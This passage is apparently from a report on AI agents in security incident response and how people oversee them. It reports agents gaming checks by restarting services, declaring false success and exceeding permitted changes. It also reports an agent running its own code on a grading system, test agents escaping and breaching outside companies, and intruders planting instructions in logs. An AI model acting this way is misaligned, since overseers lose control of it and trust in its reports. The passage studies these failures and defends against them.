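*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a related agent built on another 14-billion-parameter model. At each step, the agent estimates which of the same six recovery goals the team has reached, proposes three actions, and simulates three complete recoveries from each. It chooses the action with the lowest average cost and predicts the alerts that should follow. If the real alerts differ, the agent revises its theory of the attack, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and plans again.

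Checking what happens after an action catches an error that agreement between proposals can miss. If the agent suspends the clerk's account because it believes the intruder is using it, and logins to the file server continue, the theory was wrong, however consistent the predictions were. By then the wrong action has already happened, so the method suits steps that are easy to undo.

On the same four datasets, the agent recovered up to 23% faster than the same three models from 2025 and failed about as often. Recovery time was again measured in units rather than minutes. Each action added one unit, a superfluous action added one more, and a plan that never reached recovery scored 20. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were superfluous, but the agent also used GPT-5.2 for advice, so the judge may have been too lenient on plans that followed its own reasoning.

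The agent predicted alerts fairly well during attacks but poorly during normal activity, because false alarms follow no pattern. A burst of ordinary false alarms could therefore lead the agent to abandon a correct theory. The revising step improved the results less than the other parts, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the plans in the tests being short, typically five actions.

Planning those five actions took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. That would use up most of the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports before the agent ran its first command. The delay matters less in eradication and recovery, which take hours or days. A scripted playbook could isolate the laptop immediately while the agent plans the rest of the response. Gao and colleagues name planning time as the main limitation, and it would grow on larger networks.

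### Can agents repair a live system?

Hammar's and Gao's tests end with a written plan. Other researchers have tested how AI agents handle problems in whole systems, mostly outages. Their benchmarks typically use Kubernetes, software that runs an application as many small services across a group of servers.

*ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) gives the agent saved records of an outage and asks for the cause. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) break a running system and have the agent repair it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does the same but keeps breaking the system for an hour. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a copy of a hacked server's disk and asks what happened and how to clean up. The ITBench-AA result below comes from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *ITBench-AA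 Benchmark*, in late November, and the other results come from the original papers.

| Benchmark | Published | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | May 2026 | Find the causes of 59 outages | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SREGym | May 2026 | Diagnose and repair 90 faults | 60.7% for doing both (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) |
| SecRespond | July 2026 | Investigate 10 hacked servers and plan the clean-up | 79.0% for detection, 65.7% for planning (Claude Opus 4.7) |
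| SRE-Marathon | September 2026 | Handle about 60 overlapping faults | 41.3 out of 100 |
| Incident-Arena | October 2026 | Make 20 repairs that last | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Diagnosis is improving quickly. The best score on ITBench-AA was 47% when the benchmark launched in May. Marking is strict, because an agent that misses any cause gets nothing for that attempt, and one that names the single cause plus one service that was not at fault gets half. OpenRCA, an older benchmark of 335 real failures, tests whether a model can identify the faulty component, the reason and the time. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model in OpenRCA's original test solved about 11%, but the tasks differ too much to treat the two scores as a trend.

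Longer investigations don't necessarily help. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that agents that investigate too much tend to add symptoms to their list of causes.

Agents also settle too early on the wrong fault. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's agent often leaves files unread and tends to choose the first anomaly it finds. Clark and colleagues found the same problem in every agent they tested. Some agents found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the fault they were already investigating. When the researchers added small, unrelated disturbances, the best agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.7%. A consistency check would not reliably catch this problem, because three proposals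 that start from the same wrong anomaly can easily agree.

Scores fall much further on unfamiliar failures. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems that SREGym took from older benchmarks, but only 28% of those with new kinds of failure. In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors. In the runs that Clark and colleagues describe, no agent proposed examining the disk, and all of them blamed the application. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. A company should still test an agent on its own past outages, because average scores can mislead. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) found in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that choosing a diagnosis method by its results on other systems picked the worse one for up to 5 of 11 systems.

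Agents tested in SREGym that misdiagnosed a problem still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes they kept trying until something worked. Repairing a system without knowing the cause may be fine for an outage where every attempt is harmless, but it is dangerous after a breach, because a server can run normally while the intruder still has access.

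An agent can also pass a weak test by clearing an alert without fixing the fault. Clark and colleagues note that repeatedly restarting services could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, because this cleared the alert even though the defect remained. Fu and colleagues therefore keep traffic running for three minutes after the agent finishes. They also restart the service or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent made only permitted changes and left the data intact.

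Under those rules, agents often found the fix easily but still failed the trial. They took the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials failed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests was still clearing. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept adjusting a system it had already fixed. In one common case, it raised a connection limit past the permitted maximum.

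More reasoning raised pass rates only slightly. Across eight of the models, the average rose from 39.2% at the lowest of five effort levels to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled. Ordinary software could help more by removing the agent's permission to make changes once the planned repair is in place, and by keeping the incident open until the service has run normally under load and after a restart.

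Few of these tests compare automated methods with people. One exception is DBA-Bench, a database benchmark cited by Fu and colleagues, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. Fu and colleagues also cite a study in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. A correct diagnosis is therefore not enough reason to let an agent make the repair.

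SRE-Marathon is the hardest of these tests because several faults are active at once. Tian and colleagues start the agent every two minutes and give it 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. The agent earns a third of the credit for grouping a fault's alerts correctly, a third for locating the cause and a third for the repair, and it loses half its total score if it ever attempts a forbidden operation. Agents often grouped the alerts and located the cause but almost never completed a repair in time. The schedule is harsher than normal work, with about six faults active on average, each for four to twelve minutes, but it resembles a bad day, when a company would most want help.

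SecRespond most closely resembles the wholesaler's breach. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions on each server raised an alert, and the rest left only traces on the disk. Agents followed up the alerts well but often missed evidence that had raised none. Across the 23 models, detection averaged 75.4% for evidence such as malicious files and processes, and 58.8% for mechanisms that let an intruder return, such as a hidden account or scheduled task. The administrator account that the wholesaler's intruder created at 10:22 belongs to the second group, which agents missed more often.

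The clean-up plans usually began correctly, by stopping a malicious process or deleting its file, but left out steps such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business service still worked. No model fully detected and cleaned up even one server. Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, marked the reports. Claude also took the test, so its lead should be read with some caution. It refused one of the ten tasks on safety grounds, so its scores cover only the other nine. Hugging Face met the same kind of refusal during a real breach.

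### Evidence the intruder can write

In a security incident, unlike a disk failure, someone may be trying to mislead the investigation. Logs record what users send to a system, including names and text typed into forms, so an outsider can insert text into them. An intruder who controls a machine may also be able to alter or delete its records. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI agents, describes how an agent can mistake untrusted content for an instruction. False evidence that contains no instruction can also do harm if it points the agent to an innocent account.

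An intruder can also cause damage by triggering a defence, as Enriquez showed in a test network where Defender disabled all 18 accounts. A planner with more actions to choose from gives an intruder more ways to do this.

Consistency-based abstention is a weak defence here. All three proposals rely on the same log, so a convincing false entry can make them agree. The calibration guarantee doesn't apply, because an intruder can create cases unlike those in the calibration set.

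The best protection is a record that the intruder can't change, so each machine should send its logs to separate storage as it writes them and have no right to edit them afterwards. Before a planner acts on an entry from a suspect server, it should confirm the entry in a system the intruder doesn't control. If the file server's log shows the warehouse manager logging in at 10:09, Entra's sign-in record or the manager's phone may show whether the login was real.

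Besides asking the model three times, a company could vary the evidence. It would run the planner once with the full logs and once without the suspect machine's records or any text that outsiders can write. If the recommended action changes, it depends on evidence that the intruder could have planted, and a person should review it. This method would need testing first, because removing the text also removes genuine clues, and too many changed recommendations would overwhelm the analysts.

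Limits on the agent have to work even when the model is completely deceived. In SRE-Marathon, every change passes through a separate program that checks the target, confines the agent to its own part of the system, limits the number of changes per session and records forbidden attempts. Incident-Arena's agents can read measurements and logs but not change them, and their permissions cover only the current repair. The same limits would suit a company's response agent. They also need testing. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own code on the grading system.

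Automatic responses that outsiders can provoke need a further precaution, because the alert may be genuine. Anyone can enter wrong passwords for someone else's account, so a rule that locks an account after several failures lets a stranger lock out the finance director. Slowing down the source of the attempts and asking for a second factor stops most guessing without locking the director out. More generally, if outsiders can set off an alert, the automatic response should target the source of the activity, not the person named in the alert. Responses against the source also need limits, because many genuine customers may share one network address.

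A digital twin also helps here, because it can show that disconnecting the payment server stops payments whether or not the evidence against the server is genuine. The wholesaler can also use the twin for rehearsals, in which staff add a harmless entry to the test logs that falsely implicates a healthy machine, then check whether the planner proposes disconnecting it. They should repeat the rehearsal whenever they change the model, its instructions or the sources it reads.

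## How well people check what automation proposes

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person reading a proposal and approving or rejecting it. Hammar's planner gives its plan to an operator, the wholesaler's playbook waits for approval before it suspends an administrator, and AWS made peer review mandatory after the Cost Explorer interruption. Such a step is useful only if the harm it prevents outweighs the delay it adds. Experiments give a fair idea of how many errors reviewers catch, which depends heavily on what they are shown.

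### Faster work, mostly with good advice

Microsoft ran the early large trials of a generative assistant for security staff, testing its own Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals that winter. Everyone investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, answered questions about them and wrote a summary. A random half of each group had the assistant. Novices with it were 35% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it, while professionals with it were 7% more accurate and 23% faster.

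Professionals took 26% longer with the assistant on questions about how to respond, probably because it often needed more than 20 seconds to open. The summaries they wrote with it contained 49% more of the key facts, but the grading, done by a model, did not cover unfounded claims, the fault that Kramer's analysts kept finding. Novices believed the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it finished only five minutes later. The gap was that small partly because some people in that group gave up early.

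Later trials had similar results. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that 181 administrators who troubleshot logins and devices were about 35% more accurate with the assistant and took 30% less time. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), 162 administrators managed access policies in Entra, and those with an AI agent were 48% more accurate and 43% faster.

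Live operations are harder to measure. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, across 95,522 incidents. There was no reliable difference in the first two months, but by the third, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster. Adopters may also have hired more analysts, so the study can't show that the assistant caused the gain. Its main analysis also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably include the worst breaches.

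The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) and Dropzone AI tested Dropzone's product in a trial with 148 security staff. Staff who used it finished one investigation 45% faster and another 61% faster than those who didn't. According to the press release, they were also 22% and 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores from the same report of 97% with the product and 86% without it in one investigation, and 85% and 81% in the other. These gaps are much smaller, so the speed results are safer to quote.

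The sellers were involved in all of these trials, though the alliance says Dropzone did not influence its analysis. The larger problem for a team deciding on an approval step is that the trials measured how much an assistant helps, while an approval step is meant to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### The email that the AI called harmless

Automation bias means accepting a wrong suggestion because a machine made it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the error of acting on bad advice from that of missing a problem the machine didn't flag.

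*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how well security analysts check an AI agent's verdicts. Microsoft hired 167 analysts, paid them for speed and accuracy, and gave each one 25 real emails that its staff had reported as suspicious. Some analysts worked alone. Others saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, along with a note that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. Bono planted two mistakes among the verdicts each of these analysts saw: a harmless email labeled "malicious", and a malicious email labeled "not malicious" with a plausible reason taken from a similar harmless message.

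Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that it called harmless, while analysts working alone missed 17% of the same emails. Analysts with the agent wrongly called the planted false alarms malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that analysts were not "prone to rubber-stamping" therefore applies only to the "malicious" verdicts. Part of the gap on missed attacks may come from the order of the queue, because the analysts with the agent came across the planted attack in a long run of harmless emails.

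Deferring to the agent also reduced false alarms. Analysts working alone flagged 35% of the harmless emails as malicious, while those working with the agent flagged 14%.

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. The table applies the trial's rates to 100 malicious emails and assumes, as Bono did, that the agent calls 20 of them harmless.

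| Who checks the emails the agent calls harmless | Attacks missed, out of 20 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | None |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 9 | 14% |
| Analysts who don't see it | 3 | 35% |

Even biased analysts would catch more than half of the agent's misses, which is more than the "minimal" benefit Bono describes. But they would have to read hundreds of harmless emails to do it. A small team could reasonably let the agent close these emails and have analysts judge a random tenth of them without seeing its verdict. That would show how often the agent misses an attack, which the team can't otherwise know.

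The miss rate can be much higher than a fifth. In tests reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown an attack. As a result, the analysts' queue was missing 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found.

Analysts on a real job show a similar tendency. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC and built an AI agent that investigates alerts and drafts the report. On 108 tickets, analysts reused the agent's text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. By the study's counts, they lowered the agent's verdict 34 times, raised it only twice, and accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Nobody rechecked those 38 independently, so the agent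 may have been right about all of them, or the analysts may have missed errors.

Research outside security has found less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix an error in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting mistakes larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both the US Military Academy group and the general public rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work than when crowd workers judged matters in which they had no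 stake.

Bono's participants were professional analysts, not crowd workers, doing a familiar task for performance pay, and their miss rate still rose from 17% to 46%.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Approval fatigue is a different failure. People get so many requests that they stop reading them closely, whether or not they trust the machine.

Claude Code, the agent that Grigorev used, needs its user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are harmless.

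An experiment in the August article is stronger evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own files at risk and may have been more careless than they are at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Low stakes alone don't explain the decline, however, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

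Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they do seem to read some requests. (Rejecting a plan often just means wanting something done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same vigilance.)

Many people avoid the interruptions by turning off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that users grant more freedom as they gain experience.

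People also sometimes fail to review finished work. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 professional developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it to a project, and 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the share who always check may be lower.

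Replacing the tired reviewer with a second model is a serious option, and Anthropic has made it the default for most of its coding customers, but it isn't a complete answer for incident response. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the automatic checker let 17% through, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and many repairs during an incident are changes of this kind.

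### What slips past a reviewer

Suppose the wholesaler's security contractor runs an AI agent that proposes 200 actions a day, of which 4 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 75% of the errors visible to them stops 3 and lets 1 through.

Now suppose the reviewer reads only the agent's own summary of each case, and half of the errors don't show there. Two errors are visible and the reviewer catches 1.5 of them on average. The other 0.5 slip through along with the 2 invisible ones, so 2.5 wrong actions go ahead each day. In general, if *E* proposals are wrong, a share *v* of the errors is visible and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, then

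errors let through = *E* × (1 − *v* × *c*)

When *v* is 0.5, the reviewer can see only half of the 4 errors, so even one who catches every visible error lets 2 through. A careless reviewer who sees all the evidence but catches only half of the errors also lets 2 through. Training reviewers and urging them to be careful raise only *c*, the share of visible errors they catch. A reviewer who catches as few as Anthropic's testers did would let through about 3.5 of the 4.

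If the agent has misread the evidence, its summary won't show the error. Suppose it mistakes the intruder's login for the warehouse manager's. The summary will then say that the manager logged in from the infected laptop, and the proposal to suspend the manager will seem reasonable. Only the log or a call to the manager can reveal the mistake, so a check needs evidence that doesn't come from the system being checked. Even that doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI's on-call staff had traced the alert correctly but still advised against stopping the hacking test.

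Automated reviewers need independence too. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a model that reviewed its own conclusion in the same context could introduce new errors. With the same model and data, a system that had a separate reviewer test the conclusion and required stronger evidence to close an alert cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In tests, the checker did worse when it could read the explanations. People who read a fluent justification first can be persuaded in the same way, as Grigorev was when the destroy command came with a reason that sounded logical.

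Analysts at the university's SOC demanded independent evidence without being told to. They distrusted the agent's written account of its lookups, even when it was correct, and used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then had ordinary software attach a screenshot of each source page. The text-only model could not have invented these images. Over the next two months, analysts used the agent on 105 more tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those tickets.

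A screenshot can't show a lookup that the agent never made, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* strongly links missed attacks to incomplete searches. A fixed list of the lookups required for each type of alert, with blanks for any the agent didn't make, would help the reviewer notice what is missing.

### Requests worth reading

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what an approval screen should contain in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers, each shown one of four screens, made 960 decisions on an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file. The request looked fine unless the reviewer knew the agent had built the file from raw invoices.

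| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

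Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen's lead over the full log could be due to chance, though the screen was also quicker to read. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with either one, at 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

Better screens take longer to review and lead reviewers to refuse more sound proposals. At the contractor, reviewing 200 requests a day would take 111 minutes with the fullest screen and 54 with the barest. The reviewer would refuse about 28 of the 196 sound proposals with the fullest screen, compared with 16 with the barest. These figures are probably optimistic, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in fifty is likely to check less carefully.

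The contractor can give the reviewer enough time by having the software ask for approval less often. If 160 of the 200 actions each affect a single laptop or account and are easy to undo, the software can take them without asking, subject to a cap. The reviewer then has nearly three minutes for each of the other 40 in the same 111 minutes. Errors among the 160 will go through, so this works only if someone can easily spot and reverse them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of approvals, which is to approve a whole plan once. The software must then hold the agent to that plan, or the agent could take steps that nobody has reviewed.

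The same review found that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on one line, the form that tells the reader least. A useful request would state the consequence and how to undo the action, for example: "Suspend the finance manager's account. The account also runs tonight's payroll at 22:00. To undo, re-enable it; email returns in about 40 minutes." Ordinary software should add the payroll warning from the company's records, because an agent that has overlooked the payroll won't mention it.

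Refusing a proposed action should also be as easy as approving it. In the *Bias in the Loop* (2025) experiment, people corrected AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. If operators can approve with one click but must write a reason to refuse, they will approve too often.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*. This suits slower decisions, such as whether a server is clean enough to reconnect, but there is no time for it in an emergency. The pathologists' larger errors under time pressure suggest that asking someone to decide in a hurry is a poor safeguard.

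Planting errors is the only direct way for a team to learn how many mistakes its own reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment shows how to do this safely, because it changed only the text on the screen and approving the request ran nothing dangerous. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A team should therefore collect results over several months and use them to improve the screens before it blames anyone.

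### The skill of people who only supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves people the hard ones. Operators have to monitor a system that rarely fails, which people do badly. When it does fail, they have to take over using skills they no longer practise. The more reliable the system, the less practice they get, so the most reliable systems may require the most operator training.

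This argument applies to alert triage. In the university's SOC, the agent was unsure about 26 alerts that analysts closed as benign, and 15 of those came from one rule about a type of network tunnel. Analysts knew that students there often set up such tunnels, but no tool recorded this, and people learn it by working through the queue. Banstola and colleagues gave the agent only to analysts whom managers judged experienced, all with at least six months in the job, so that they would be more likely to notice its errors. A SOC that gives every newcomer an agent from the first day may have nobody with that experience in two years.

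People can answer correctly with an AI's help without learning. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood the most when they had learned the least. A manager could overlook this and conclude that cheaper staff with a model will be enough, because novices gained the most from Microsoft's assistant.

Bainbridge's concern about lost skill applies less to much of triage, which consists of copying addresses from one browser tab to another and teaches little after the first month. Banstola and colleagues link this monotony to fatigue and to analysts leaving, and those who leave take their skills with them. Tired people also do worse work. In the Cloud Security Alliance's trial, the reports of analysts without AI lost 27% of their detail over the study, while those of analysts with it held steady.

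So a SOC should automate the copying but keep its analysts practised at making judgements. Analysts could work one shift a month without the agent and then compare their verdicts with the agent's, which would also provide the independent check on "benign" alerts that is needed given Bono's results. Newcomers could do their first months of triage by hand. The wholesaler's staff should also occasionally suspend a test account and restore a server without the playbook, so that they have done both before the playbook fails.

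## Official guidance and a design for human oversight

If people approve only some actions, someone has to decide beforehand which ones. Public bodies now advise on that choice, but most of their advice is voluntary, and some is meant for AI laboratories, whose problems differ from the furniture wholesaler's.

### What public bodies recommend

In NIST's general guidance on incident response, published in April 2025, Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools automatically quarantine malware, move a compromised computer to an isolated network or halt an infected program. They suggest the same for an internet provider responding to a flood of traffic, if the organisation has authorised it. They recommend more strongly that responders be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, alongside the automatic measures or instead of them. A product that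 isolates machines but gives responders no manual control falls short of that recommendation, however accurate it is.

Guidance on AI agents is much more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under the guidance, designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, based on the action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. An agent that is unsure should stop and refer the matter to a person.

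Taken literally, the low-risk limit would keep agents out of most security work, since even the logs of a small breach can contain customers' names and working passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave looser advice on cyber defence in July. It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security, starting with lower-risk uses and then giving agents more freedom, with human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The wholesaler can come close to following all of this advice if an agent investigates and proposes a response while tested scripts contain the incident.

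*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported on 29 September that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still used "AI".

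The term "SI control incident" appears in the ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they can also apply to companies that deploy agents. According to the National Law Review, an SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. The AI system causes the incident, whereas in an ordinary security incident a system is the target. OpenAI's escaped test agents fit the definition well.

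The three agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit badly configured systems. Operators should therefore restrict an agent's access, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and keep it away from the monitors and logs. When an agent oversteps its limits, software should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents. Before a restart, staff should rebuild from verified copies, test the monitors and shutdown mechanisms, and replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it.

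Senior leaders must also be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Their approval guarantees little if they lack the key fact, as OpenAI's leaders did in July. Replaying the agents' actions tests the repaired network regardless of what leaders know, but it might still have missed the agents' next escape route because it repeats only what they did last time.

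NIST plans further guidance but has set no dates. Its Internal Report 8621, published in November, summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST will update the guidance by Nelson and colleagues to cover attacks on AI systems, and may add a part on AI that malfunctions or is misused. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react. The report concludes that the traditional stages of response "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI".

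The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports a concern from the same workshop that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to many tools and services, so responders would also have to revoke its credentials and permissions. This applies whether the agent is the intruder or the defender's own software.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a binding rule on human oversight, but it will apply to few incident response tools because it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act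 and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The listed uses include safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas and electricity supply. The Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, even if they defend a power company. It also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, such as most scripted playbooks and RPA robots.

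A tool that isolates infected laptops is therefore unlikely to be high-risk. One that also operates a water company's valves could be, and so could one that an employer uses to evaluate staff behaviour, which is another listed use. A security product that scores employees' unusual behaviour could become high-risk if the personnel department started using the scores.

### Harm done by other people's agents

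TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, argues that *Key practices* for laboratories are of limited use to the organisations their agents break into. It reports that between July and October four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation during training or testing, and that about half reached an outside party. The victims included Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, and none was training or testing an agent when it was hit.

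The complaint is partly fair. The October practices do tell AI companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and a victim can treat the intrusion like any other breach, using NIST's ordinary guidance. But the notice may arrive too late to be useful. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to the same piece, and Google took about four months to confirm that its model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep the relevant logs for 90 days. A victim that did so would have had six days to save its evidence after OpenAI's notice, and would already have lost it by the time Google confirmed its breaches. Keeping sign-in and administration logs for a year would have covered both delays.

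The three agencies' definition of a control incident excludes cases where an agent obeys instructions planted by an outsider, because they count the agent's actions as instructed. This makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know why a model departed from its task. But a company that runs a response agent faces planted instructions more often than a model that departs from its task on its own, since intruders can write in the logs the agent reads. The company should investigate any unauthorised action by its agent, whoever prompted it.

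### Eight actions and four modes

Saul (2026), who manages incident response for AWS customers, told the NIST workshop that teams should work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. The table below applies this advice to the wholesaler and gives each action one of four modes.

An action that *runs alone* needs no human attention. An action that *runs and can be undone* happens immediately, and the software notifies a named person who can reverse it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls this kind of supervision "human-on-the-loop". An action that *waits for approval* runs only after a person approves it. For an action *done by a person*, software may collect the facts, but it has no credentials that would let it perform the action.

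| Action | Reach if it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | Cost of delay | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the incident for responders | A few responders | Yes, by correcting the text | Small | Runs alone |
| Publish an update | All customers | Partly, since a correction won't reach everyone | Moderate, as customers decide without the facts | Waits for approval |
| Notify a regulator | The whole company | No, though later notices can add to it | Small until the deadline is near | Done by a person |
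| Isolate a laptop | One employee | Yes, within minutes | Large, as the intruder can reach other machines | Runs and can be undone |
| Suspend an administrator | One person and every system the account runs | Yes, but slowly, and missed jobs need rerunning | Very large | Waits for approval |
| Block traffic company-wide | All staff and customers | The block, yes; the lost orders, no | Very large if ransomware is spreading | Waits for approval |
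| Restore from backup | Everyone who uses the system | Only if someone kept a copy of its current state | Moderate to large, as the system stays down | Waits for approval |
| Delete data | One mailbox, or the whole company | No | Almost none | Done by a person |

Suspending an administrator is the hardest decision in the table, because a mistake in either direction is serious. An intruder with that account can undo every other containment measure. But the wholesaler has only a handful of administrators, and an intruder could fake suspicious behaviour to get them locked out. The approval step protects against wrongful lockouts. While waiting for approval, the software can limit what an intruder could do by withdrawing only the account's rights to create users, change security settings and access backups. This barely affects a genuine administrator who is reading email at the time.

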